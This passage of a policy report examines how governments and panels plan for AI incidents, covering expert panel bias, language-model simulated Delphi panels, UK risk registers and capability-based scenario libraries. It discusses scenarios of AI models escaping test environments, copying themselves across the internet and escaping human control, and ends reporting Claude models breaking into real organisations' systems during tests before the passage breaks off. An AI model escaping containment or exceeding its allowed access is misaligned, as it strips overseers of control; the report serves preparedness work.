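AI companies also prepare for incidents themselves. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. According to Ya Libnan's repost, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), the executives most expect a cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet, electricity or water. The causes they consider include a swarm of AI agents escaping a company's own testing environment and a criminal finding an unexpected use for a public model. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

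Much of this planning concerns politics. The companies expect public anger and hasty legislation, and they want to educate members of Congress and influence the resulting laws. Their exercises may not settle practical responsibilities, such as who restores the water supply. Public planners could still use the scenarios as a list of what people inside the companies fear.

Axios also reported that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months, which means by about October 2027. Soon afterwards, Anthropic described AI systems that could copy themselves unstoppably across the internet and considered this only a few months away, according to a report by the Czech television channel ČT24, *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*. Amodei had warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars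 in damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security company Expel, calling the idea "far-fetched". Expel sells protection against attacks, so it had little to gain from playing the danger down.

The insiders' expectation is one of the few forecasts of an AI incident by developers' staff that could soon be scored, but it is too vague as reported. Axios did not define "major", say how many people it asked or give their probabilities. An organiser could fix this now by defining the event and asking staff at several companies, and a group of outsiders, to estimate its probability. The event could be an attack or escape involving AI that leaves at least a million people without banking, internet, electricity or water for 24 hours before 9 October 2027. Asking a dozen such questions about events of different sizes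 would help measure the staff's calibration.

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models promise to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and to use them to model how harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity. They must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

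The code lets each company decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail. The scenarios are meant to show whether the company's safeguards are adequate, so they can stop where a ministry's work would begin. The companies report to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. Unlike the companies, the AI Office could compare several developers' scenarios for the same risk and look for events that only one developer thought of.

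### How one employer can move a median

An invented example shows how much a group of colleagues can affect a panel's estimate. Ten outsiders estimate the chance that a model will escape from a certain developer within three years. They answer 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 40%, so their median is 11%. Five of the developer's employees, who have all read the same internal security review, then join the panel.

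They might answer 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5% if the review reassured them, or 30, 30, 35, 35 and 40% if it alarmed them.

| How the organiser counts the answers | Median if staff are reassured | Median if staff are alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 11% | 11% |
| All 15 people equally | 5% | 20% |
| The five employees' median as one answer | 10% | 12% |

One extreme answer has little effect on the median, but five similar answers can shift it substantially, even if they are moderate. In the reassured case, the median falls by more than half, while the mean falls only from 14.5% to 10.9%.

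The shift may be justified. If the security review was thorough, 5% may be the best estimate available, and an organiser who counts the five employees as one discards most of the review's information. The organiser cannot tell from the numbers alone whether this is so, and needs to know what the review found.

### Using staff without letting them dominate

One solution is to treat staff as witnesses. They tell the panel what they know before the first round and answer questions, but they don't estimate probabilities. If a company's alarm failed in two of five drills, for example, every panellist can take that into account. Witnesses can still steer a panel by choosing what to mention. Organisers can make this harder by sending every developer the same written questions and by interviewing an engineer separately from a manager. The panel also loses the estimates of any employees who are good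 forecasters.

In the 1980s, a government laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute each conducted a large study of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, and reached very different estimates for the same sites. Regulators and the industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out how to avoid such disagreements. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical.

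The committee separated the roles that an ordinary panel mixes. A resource expert presents data impartially. A proponent argues for a particular model of how earthquakes behave. Evaluators question the proponents and weigh all the models, including those they would not have chosen. An integrator then combines the evaluations into a distribution meant to represent the range of views informed specialists would hold. Separate reviewers check the process. People may change roles during a study but must make clear which role they are in.

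On an AI panel, a developer's engineer could be a resource expert on alarms and logs, and its head of safety could be the proponent of the claim that its safeguards work. A proponent from a rival company or a university would argue the opposite. This arrangement suits developers' staff well because it gives them a legitimate role in which to defend their employer openly. However, the most thorough seismic studies take years, by which time the AI models in question would be obsolete, so an AI panel would have to borrow the roles but finish in weeks.

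A cap on votes per employer is much simpler and works even when nobody knows which way the staff are biased. But it penalises a large company whose employees disagree with one another. Publishing the results with and without staff avoids the need to choose a cap. The planner can then test a decision against both medians, as Karger advises for experts and superforecasters, and ask for more evidence if the two medians would lead to different choices. On a small panel, though, readers may be able to work out what each employee said.

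Disclosing panelists' employers and shareholdings is easy, but it can make bias worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When this conflict was disclosed to the estimators, the advisers inflated their advice further, and the estimators did not discount it enough to compensate. Disclosure works better when it is used to apply a rule, such as a cap or a separate tally for panelists with conflicts, than when readers must adjust for the conflict themselves.

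Anonymity protects staff whose estimates would embarrass their employer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used anonymity and reported only combined results to limit the influence of panellists with commercial interests. But anonymity does not correct a bias that panellists sincerely hold. Organisers could record each panellist's type of employer and publish estimates by type, without names or companies.

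Anonymity in the published report may not be enough to let an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement speak candidly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that such agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Six of them signed anonymously. California has since given legal protection to some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but telling a panel about an ordinary near miss is not that kind of report. An organiser who wants candid evidence should therefore get the company's written permission in advance, covering named topics and including a promise not to ask who said what. Former employees are another option, but they may still own shares or be under contract, and their knowledge of the company goes out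 of date within months.

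## Language models as simulated panel members

Replacing panellists with a language model creates an extreme version of a panel of colleagues, because one system produces every answer. Organisers try it because human panels are slow and expensive. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour (Lorenz and Fritz, *Scalable Delphi*, 2026).

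Work on AI risk also needs many estimates. SaferAI's nine models of cybercrime required thousands, and rating government capabilities against scenarios would take thousands more. Sometimes organisers cannot assemble a panel at all. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) notes that researchers have delayed or abandoned surveys of security experts because too few replied, and that they still lack guidance on when simulated respondents are acceptable.

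### A Delphi panel without people

Lorenz and Fritz keep the ordinary Delphi procedure but use a language model in every role. The organisers write a briefing with the question, the evidence and the assumptions. They send it to the model five times, each time with a different persona, which is a description of an expert. For cybersecurity, the personas are a defender who monitors networks, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

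Each persona gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. The model then acts as mediator and summarises the answers, and the personas use the summary to revise their estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study this way in about 11 minutes per model. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, an organiser can rerun a panel whenever the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study of melting ice sheets. When they added newer observations to the briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%.

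### Tests against known answers

To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz took three security benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate, and asked the personas to estimate it from the other systems' results. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between the estimates and the true figures was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems.

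Most of this skill came from knowing the names of the AI systems. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation was negative without names or benchmark descriptions and rose above 0.9 with both. The personas were mostly placing a known system among its known rivals, which is much easier than estimating the damage from an escaped model. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than every system in the briefing, which is the kind of system that planners for AI incidents often ask about.

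The highest correlations also partly reflect easy distinctions. One benchmark, BountyBench, covers finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws, and AI systems are far better at fixing flaws than at finding them. A rule that used only the average for each task reached a correlation of 0.79. Within a single task, the simulated panels' correlation was 0.71. Their ranges were too narrow to rely on, containing the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

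### Tests against human panels

The researchers also gave simulated panels the questions from the Cybench workshop, where two groups of specialists had given estimates that differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed by 5 points on average from those of the group with the higher estimates. Claude Opus 4.1's tended to be higher than that group's, and differed from them by about 13 points on average. GPT-5.1 therefore looks accurate only when compared with the higher group, and a planner would not have learned of the lower group's view from either simulated panel.

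In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for quantities. The table gives the median estimates for criminals with the most capable AI considered.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

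Multiplying the medians gives 12,000 attacks a year from the human figures and 157,500 from Claude Opus 4.1's. Both models gave similar reasons, such as pressure from law enforcement and a limited supply of victims, so a planner could not have learned from the reasons why the numbers differed.

SaferAI's own simulation erred in the other direction. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one round of estimates, because a second made little difference. For the same ransomware scenario, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and at most 15% away. But the simulated quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The two teams used different models and different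 instructions, so it is unclear which caused the opposite errors. Planners therefore cannot correct simulated estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. The human estimates of total risk included a growing chance of very large losses as AI became more capable, but the simulated estimates did not. Some simulated experts predicted that an AI model able to solve a harder task would help criminals less, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier tasks too.

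In the eight scenarios for which SaferAI had only simulated estimates, these habits could change the conclusion. For state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the results suggested that current AI reduces the expected loss. This was partly because the personas expected AI tools to slow skilled attackers down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline figures, which removed some of the rare, large losses and lowered the average. An emergency planner who took that result literally might cut preparations because of a flaw in the ranges.

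### Machine-generated scenario ideas

A bad idea for a scenario does less harm than a bad estimate, since people can reject it. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested how language models generate such ideas for four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that connects people seeking assisted death with providers.

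Six simulated participants, with attitudes ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic, listed the immediate consequences of each use, then the consequences of those, and finally the effects on society. The researchers ran the exercise 30 times for each use. On average, a run produced 86 to 110 consequences, which software reduced to between 27 and 47 distinct risks. The researchers also asked 42 specialists and 42 members of the public to do the same exercise, and let some of them use AI.

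Specialists working without AI listed 7 to 17 risks per use, and those with AI help listed 23 to 32. Other specialists, who did not know where the risks came from, judged 93% of the AI-generated ones to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. The share was usually between 12% and 43% for risks that people proposed without AI. The judges rated the human ideas less original, but more likely and more severe.

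The machine-generated lists also had gaps. They contained almost nothing about the environment and, except for the assisted-death app, little or nothing about politics. Many entries, such as courts worldwide becoming overloaded with lawsuits about AI avatars, were too general to plan for. Seven senior specialists who reviewed the lists for the three less established uses found them broad and a helpful starting point, but added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse, and whether the school or the police would find out. That question is close to a scenario because it includes a trigger, a person at risk and the people who would need to act.

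Running the model again did not fill all the gaps. The number of new ideas levelled off after about 20 runs, which suggests that this model had few left to produce under these instructions. The study also looked at slow social effects rather than emergencies, so it is weaker evidence about attacks or escapes.

Simulated panels can also help build scenarios from a grid of scores. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a study of Germany's energy transition, Ross and Ross (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview play five experts, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. The simulated panel agreed on 15 factors with three possible states each. It then scored how strongly each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. A full grid requires 1,890 scores, far more than most human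 panels would tolerate.

A scenario counts as consistent if every factor is in the state that the other factors support most. This is less strict than ruling out pairs of outcomes, because a scenario with one unlikely pair can still be consistent if the other factors support it strongly enough. The panel also rated its confidence in each score, and a computer varied the less certain scores more widely over many runs to see which scenarios stayed consistent.

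Ross and Ross, one of whom works at Google, instructed the simulated experts to challenge one another before reaching consensus on each item, but the same model wrote both sides of each argument. They kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts so that readers could trace every decision.

### Why agreement among personas is weak evidence

Lorenz and Fritz found that the personas add little. In the first round of their ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. On the Cybench questions, replacing the five specialists with five copies of one superforecaster persona changed the panel's estimates by only two or three points. A simulated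 panel can therefore appear to reach a firm consensus when its members barely disagreed at the start.

Using models from different companies helps, but they still make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions with known answers from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula used earlier for an AI company's employees, three judges with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

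The comparison with people is rough because the measure raises the correlation. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored as 0 or 1, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no false information. The human range also comes from separate research and may not be comparable.

However, the models shared a clear bias, with all three overestimating the chance of the event in question by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were also less accurate than the human crowd. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, were between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the crowd. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Today's models are much more capable and may forecast better, but greater accuracy would not make their remaining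 errors independent.

Members of human panels could also become less independent if they privately consult the same chatbots. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and found no clear sign that the crowd had moved towards the models' errors. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Organisers can ask panellists to give their first answers without AI and to disclose any later use.

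### When the model's maker is under discussion

If a panel of Claude personas estimates the chance that a Claude model will escape, the organiser is relying on a product of the company whose safeguards are in question. Jackson and colleagues call this problem epistemic circularity. They also warn that a more capable model might give biased estimates if it recognised that people would use them to assess AI risk, though they have not measured this effect.

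An organiser can easily test whether models favour their own developers by giving the same scenario to models from several developers and swapping the company's name in the briefing. If the estimated risk falls whenever the name matches the model's developer, the organiser should discard the estimates. If it does not, the models may still share a mistaken view of AI systems in general. Under the rule of one vote per employer, the final tally would count all the personas run on one model as a single answer, listed under its developer's name.

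Confidentiality is also a problem, because a ministry might have to send a secret incident report to the company the report is about. The ministry could avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. In Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, although Llama-4 Maverick did noticeably worse on one benchmark.

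### Replacing, challenging or summarising experts

The evidence for replacing experts with language models is strongest for estimating the probability of one step in a familiar kind of attack, when the organiser can supply good background figures. It is weak for estimating the number of attackers and the damage they do, which largely determine how much a government should spend. The studies also may not be fully independent, since Fritz co-wrote both SaferAI's cybercrime study and *Scalable Delphi*. Jackson and colleagues point out that officials may trust human experts more, so even accurate simulated estimates might not persuade them. SaferAI had a specialist review every simulated estimate for plausibility, which is a sensible minimum, but a reviewer who sees the model's figure first may stay close to it.

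The case for using models to challenge experts is stronger. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, specialists with AI help listed more risks, and senior specialists found risks they had not considered in the machine-generated lists. The groups were small, and a longer list is not always better, but experts can discard weak suggestions. They should write their own lists first, so that the machine's list adds to their ideas without steering them.

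Models can also help an organiser find a badly worded question before paying anyone to answer it. In its worksheet, SaferAI asked about the average ransom and gave as background that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz ran five personas on each of two models. On each model, four of the five multiplied the figures and started from $165,000, the average across all victims. The question was meant to cover only victims who paid, and the human experts had read it that way. After the researchers reworded it, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000.

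The same episode shows a risk of using models to summarise experts' reasons. One Claude Opus 4.1 persona had read the original question correctly and answered $575,000. The mediator's summary gave the panel's average as $254,000 and mentioned that one expert's answer was notably higher, but not that this expert had read the question differently. In the next round, the persona cut its answer to $275,000. A GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its figure and explained the likely misunderstanding.

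This was one case with simulated panellists, and Lorenz and Fritz did not compare the mediator with a human facilitator. But an organiser can easily reduce the risk by using a model to group hundreds of comments by theme, then sending the panel every outlier's reasons in the expert's own words. Those reasons also need to be complete. The Claude Opus 4.1 personas that started from $165,000 never mentioned the multiplication in their written explanations, and Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the model's reasoning traces, the working text it produces before it answers.

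## How scenarios are selected for contingency plans

Panels can produce far more scenarios than a government can prepare for, so officials have to choose. They usually rank scenarios by how likely and how damaging they are, and prepare for those at the top. The main alternative is to assemble a varied set of scenarios without probabilities and look for measures that would help in many of them.

### Ranking by likelihood and impact

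The British government ranks threats in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the department responsible for a risk describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form the risk could take, excluding highly unlikely variations. The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period and scores the damage under seven headings, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the results.

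The assessment period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. Departments estimate the likelihood of a flood or an accident from data, models and expert analysis. For an attack, they assess the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability. Neither method obviously suits an AI model that breaks into a company's systems without being told to.

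Departments convert each likelihood into a score from one to five. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a local version of the register, gives the bands as below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. A risk's score can depend heavily on whom the government asks. The MIT panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, which falls in the second-highest band. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 0.14% in any five-year period, which falls in the lowest band. Part of the gap arises because the two panels considered different events. The register shows uncertainty as a line on either side of a dot, and a line covering both estimates would cross most of the chart.

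Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment excludes emerging risks from its ranking if they are more than two years away or have a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. The official method confirms the two-year limit only for malicious acts and does not mention a minimum likelihood. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* says that before the pandemic, scenarios had to meet a likelihood threshold, but it gives no figure. A minimum of one in 100,000 a year would not exclude AI catastrophes, since even the superforecasters' estimate works out at about one in 3,700 a year.

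AI, by contrast, is missing from the main ranking because the government classes it as a chronic risk. Chronic risks are long-running problems that wear down the economy, security or way of life, while acute risks are events that may need an emergency response. In 2023 the Cabinet Office wrote that AI's effects spanned both. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, lists AI among 26 chronic risks and argues that traditional estimates of probability and impact work less well for them. Its entry on AI nevertheless links the technology to cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are acute risks.

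In February 2026, a Cabinet Office minister was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next national register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister did not say that it would, but pointed to the chronic risks analysis and to a separate AI risk register at the science and technology department, which does include such scenarios. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists some of the updates in the new edition of the national register, which appeared in July. They include disruption to data infrastructure and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the plan does not mention AI among them.

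The label matters because the government handles chronic risks mainly through long-term policy and acute ones through emergency plans. The register partly makes up for the omission because it is meant to cover consequences common to many risks, whatever their cause. A hospital that loses its computers needs paper forms and extra staff whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI model. But a plan based only on consequences will not cover who can order a developer to halt a model.

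### The influenza plan that did not fit COVID-19

Britain's pandemic plan failed even though the ranking had put pandemics first. The health department estimated the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because the twentieth century had three. That is about 14% over five years, which would fall in the second-highest band of today's scale.

The 2019 assessment assumed up to 820,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic but only 200 from any other new infectious disease. The figure of 200 came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Officials treated influenza as representative of all pandemics, so they saw no need to prepare separately for a different disease on the same scale. An expert committee had cautioned that an outbreak of some other new disease was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely.

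The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials had also planned to cope with illness and death but had given little thought to stopping the spread, so they neglected testing, tracing and isolation. Successive risk assessments had mentioned a national plan for SARS, but the government did not provide it when the Inquiry asked, and the Inquiry doubts that it existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. The Inquiry still recommended a wider range of scenarios and less emphasis on likelihood, because governments should also plan for unlikely events. Limited capacity is a bigger problem for AI planning, where the sets of scenarios are longer.

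The failure of the influenza plan is stronger evidence against using one scenario to represent a whole category than against ranking scenarios. A ranking with several pandemic scenarios could have avoided the worst of this error. The government now plans for all five routes by which a disease can spread, and the use of multiple scenarios is under consideration in a review of its method, with changes due from 2027. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks using only a scenario about a criminal gang.

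### Choosing measures that work across a varied set

Under deep uncertainty, planners can start from the response instead. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in each of many futures, and prioritise the measures that keep recurring. American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers have used versions of this approach, and Mengesha and colleagues (August 2026) applied it to AI.

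They chose four classes of threat and gave each class three factors with two possible states.

| Threat class | Factors |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated or widespread? Is the harm tangible or intangible? Has AI repeatedly improved itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the user authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
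| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the user authorised? Is access concentrated or widespread? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated or widespread? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three such factors give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and took the most severe when several fitted. It aimed to cover every combination, whereas GO-Science had asked experts to vote on its combinations. The resulting library has 28 scenarios (one of the paper's charts shows 29), so at least three combinations have no scenario.

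The team then listed 65 capabilities a government might need. Each pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". A rater answers five questions for each capability in each scenario.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without preparing beforehand? | Yes or no |
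| Necessary: would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness: how much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Externalities: how much harm would the measure itself do? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe or lasting harm) |

The answers depend on when the government acts, so the rater first divides the scenario into moments. The rater then looks for the earliest moment when the measure is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the measure could reach its target. In the invented timeline of the escaped model, the need to suspend a cloud account begins at hour 0, but the developer doesn't confirm the escape until hour 20, and nobody finds the account until hour 26. A rater should therefore judge the power to suspend accounts as if the government first used it at hour 26, when it may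 achieve much less.

A government turns the ratings into priorities with a decision rule. Let A and N be 1 if the capability is applicable and necessary, and 0 if not. Let E be its effectiveness, X its externalities and S the severity of the scenario, where 3 means a threat to humanity's existence. Two of the rules are:

- No-regret: count the scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2. The capability is relevant, at least partly effective and not too costly to others.
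- Worst-case: count the scenarios in which N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S = 3. Nothing else can replace the capability in one of the most severe scenarios, and it is at least partly effective there.

A capability's score is its count divided by the total number of scenarios. Only seven scenarios are existential, so no capability can score above about 25% under the worst-case rule.

Of the 13 capabilities the team managed to rate, two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counts a capability only if it has a major effect. Under that rule, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use rose to 32%.

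All but one of the 13 capabilities would usually need preparation. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%). It was smaller for biology (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions can handle part of the response. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so missing any one of them would make the response fail. One scenario about a race to build general AI had no indispensable capability. The researchers suggest either that their list is missing capabilities needed for that scenario or that the race is not an emergency in the usual sense.

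The researchers stress that these results are illustrative. The ratings came from their own small team, and they call the collection underpowered. Coordination may also rank high partly because it is broad, since "mobilise institutions" is relevant to almost any crisis, while "contain computing power" applies to only a few. Their advice is still inexpensive enough to follow now. They recommend that governments name a lead agency for each class of crisis and check that it has working contacts at AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators.

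### A worked example

In this invented example, a ministry can afford one of three measures, which all cost the same. The last three columns show the share of the harm each measure would prevent.

| Scenario | Chance in five years | Harm | Expected loss | Backup hospital records | Round-the-clock incident desk | Spare vaccine capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to attack hospitals | 20% | $2 billion | $400 million | 50% | 10% | 0 |
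| An AI model escapes | 3% | $10 billion | $300 million | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Attackers use AI to start a pandemic | 0.5% | $50 billion | $250 million | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| A faulty AI system halts payments | 5% | $3 billion | $150 million | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| **Expected saving** | | | | **$200 million** | **$110 million** | **$75 million** |

A ministry that ranks scenarios by expected loss puts the attack on hospitals first and buys the backups. If it counts how many scenarios each measure helps in, it buys the incident desk, which helps a little in all four. If it cares only about the worst scenario and believes nothing could replace spare vaccine capacity, it buys that capacity.

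If the figures are right, the backups are the best purchase. But the 3% chance that a model escapes is a guess about something with little precedent. If the true chance were 20%, the desk would save $280 million and be a better purchase than the backups. At 12%, the two are equally good. The ministry therefore only needs to know whether its experts think the chance is above or below 12%. If they all fall on the same side, their other disagreements do not affect this choice.

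### Does leaving out probabilities hide the weighting?

Counting scenarios gives each one equal weight, and critics can fairly object that nobody has defended this weighting. Twelve of the American government's 15 National Planning Scenarios are about terrorism, so on a simple count, a measure that helps only against terrorism would score 80%, and one that helps in all the other emergencies would score 20%. The first would look four times as useful, even if nobody had decided that terrorism was four times as important.

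Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in the library acts as the weighting. Their own library is weighted in several ways. Half of the possible loss-of-control combinations involve AI that has repeatedly improved itself, because that factor has two states. The library also leans towards severe scenarios, and it fits GO-Science's "Take-Off" future better than "Slow Burn". The researchers chose the factors openly and in advance, so readers can see this weighting and dispute it. That doesn't make the weights right, but it is a real advantage over a set of scenarios that grew out of whatever its creators were worried about.

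The agreement among most of their decision rules is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The rules apply different tests to the same scenarios, so their agreement doesn't show whether a different set of scenarios would give the same result. The team repeated the comparison within each threat class, which is more informative because it amounts to giving the other three classes no weight.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, accepts part of the objection. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most work in only some, so planners must judge which scenarios are more likely. Planners who drop the probabilities also still rely on other guesses. Nobody has measured how well a government could contain an escaped model, so rating containment "partly effective" is as much a judgement as estimating a 3% chance of escape.

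The objection does not apply when a measure ranks above the alternatives under any reasonable weights. Planners can check this by recalculating the ranking with several sets of weights, including equal ones and those implied by different expert panels. In the invented example, the choice between the backups and the desk changes with the weights, so the ministry should say that its decision depends on the chance of an escape. Naming a lead agency would probably stay ahead under any reasonable weights, because it costs little and helps in nearly every case. The MIT ranking of AI risks could supply one set of weights, though it rates broad categories rather than events.

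A reasonable policy is to first fund cheap measures that help in almost every scenario in the varied set. Expensive measures that help in only one or two scenarios need at least a rough estimate of how likely those scenarios are. If the experts disagree too much to give one, officials can still choose to prepare for the worst case, but they should present that as a decision about how much risk to accept.

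### Exercises, warning signs and escalation

A tabletop exercise tests whether a written plan works. The people who would have to respond sit together while a facilitator reveals a scenario step by step, and they say what they would do at each point. In the escaped model scenario, the facilitator could announce at hour 14 that a company has reported an intrusion, and see whether anyone connects the intrusion with an AI developer. The organisers should record how long each decision takes and which phone numbers don't work.

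Britain's largest pandemic exercise, PEGASUS, brought together national departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners over three main days. According to the Cabinet Office, early findings from the exercise shaped a new pandemic strategy published in March 2026. The government also assesses its 23 national response capabilities, and it first appointed a team to challenge the results in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues see this assessment as Britain's only current route for preparing for sudden AI emergencies. It measures readiness against the reasonable worst-case scenarios, so it will not test any scenario that officials left out when selecting them.

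AI companies run their own exercises, but a ministry needs to test its own staff and legal powers. Its exercise should also include a scenario that the people who wrote the plan have not seen. Otherwise the exercise may show only that people can follow the plan when events match it.

Planners need two kinds of trigger, and it helps to write them down separately. A warning sign is a reason to revise the plan before anything has gone badly wrong. For example, planners could agree to review the escaped-model plan whenever a model enters an outside system during a test. An escalation criterion is a condition for taking stronger measures during an incident. In the timeline, it could be the discovery of a second copy at another cloud company, at which point the lead agency asks every provider to search.

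Both should refer to things people can observe. "The model has become dangerous" is a poor criterion because officials could argue about it for days. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disagreement about where a threshold lies can block joint action. Their method shows which capabilities to hold but does not specify triggers. They recommend revisiting the scenarios at signposts agreed in advance.

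Other researchers have begun to fill this gap. Gruetzemacher describes two plans for loss of control that RAND published in 2025. Somani and colleagues focus on how ready organisations are and how they coordinate with each other, and Boudreaux and colleagues outline the institutions a government should set up first. In April 2026, Gomez and colleagues proposed criteria, triggers and thresholds for escalating the international response to an AI incident.

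Gruetzemacher adds that governments should settle authority for the harshest steps, such as cutting power to data centres, at the national security level. Leaders are also more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that hospitals and food supplies could survive it, so preparing for a shutdown includes preparing those services. A response plan is useless for scenarios in which humans could never regain control, so under the framework the money would go towards making such scenarios impossible.

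### Checking the scenarios against the incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left a connection open by mistake.

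| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
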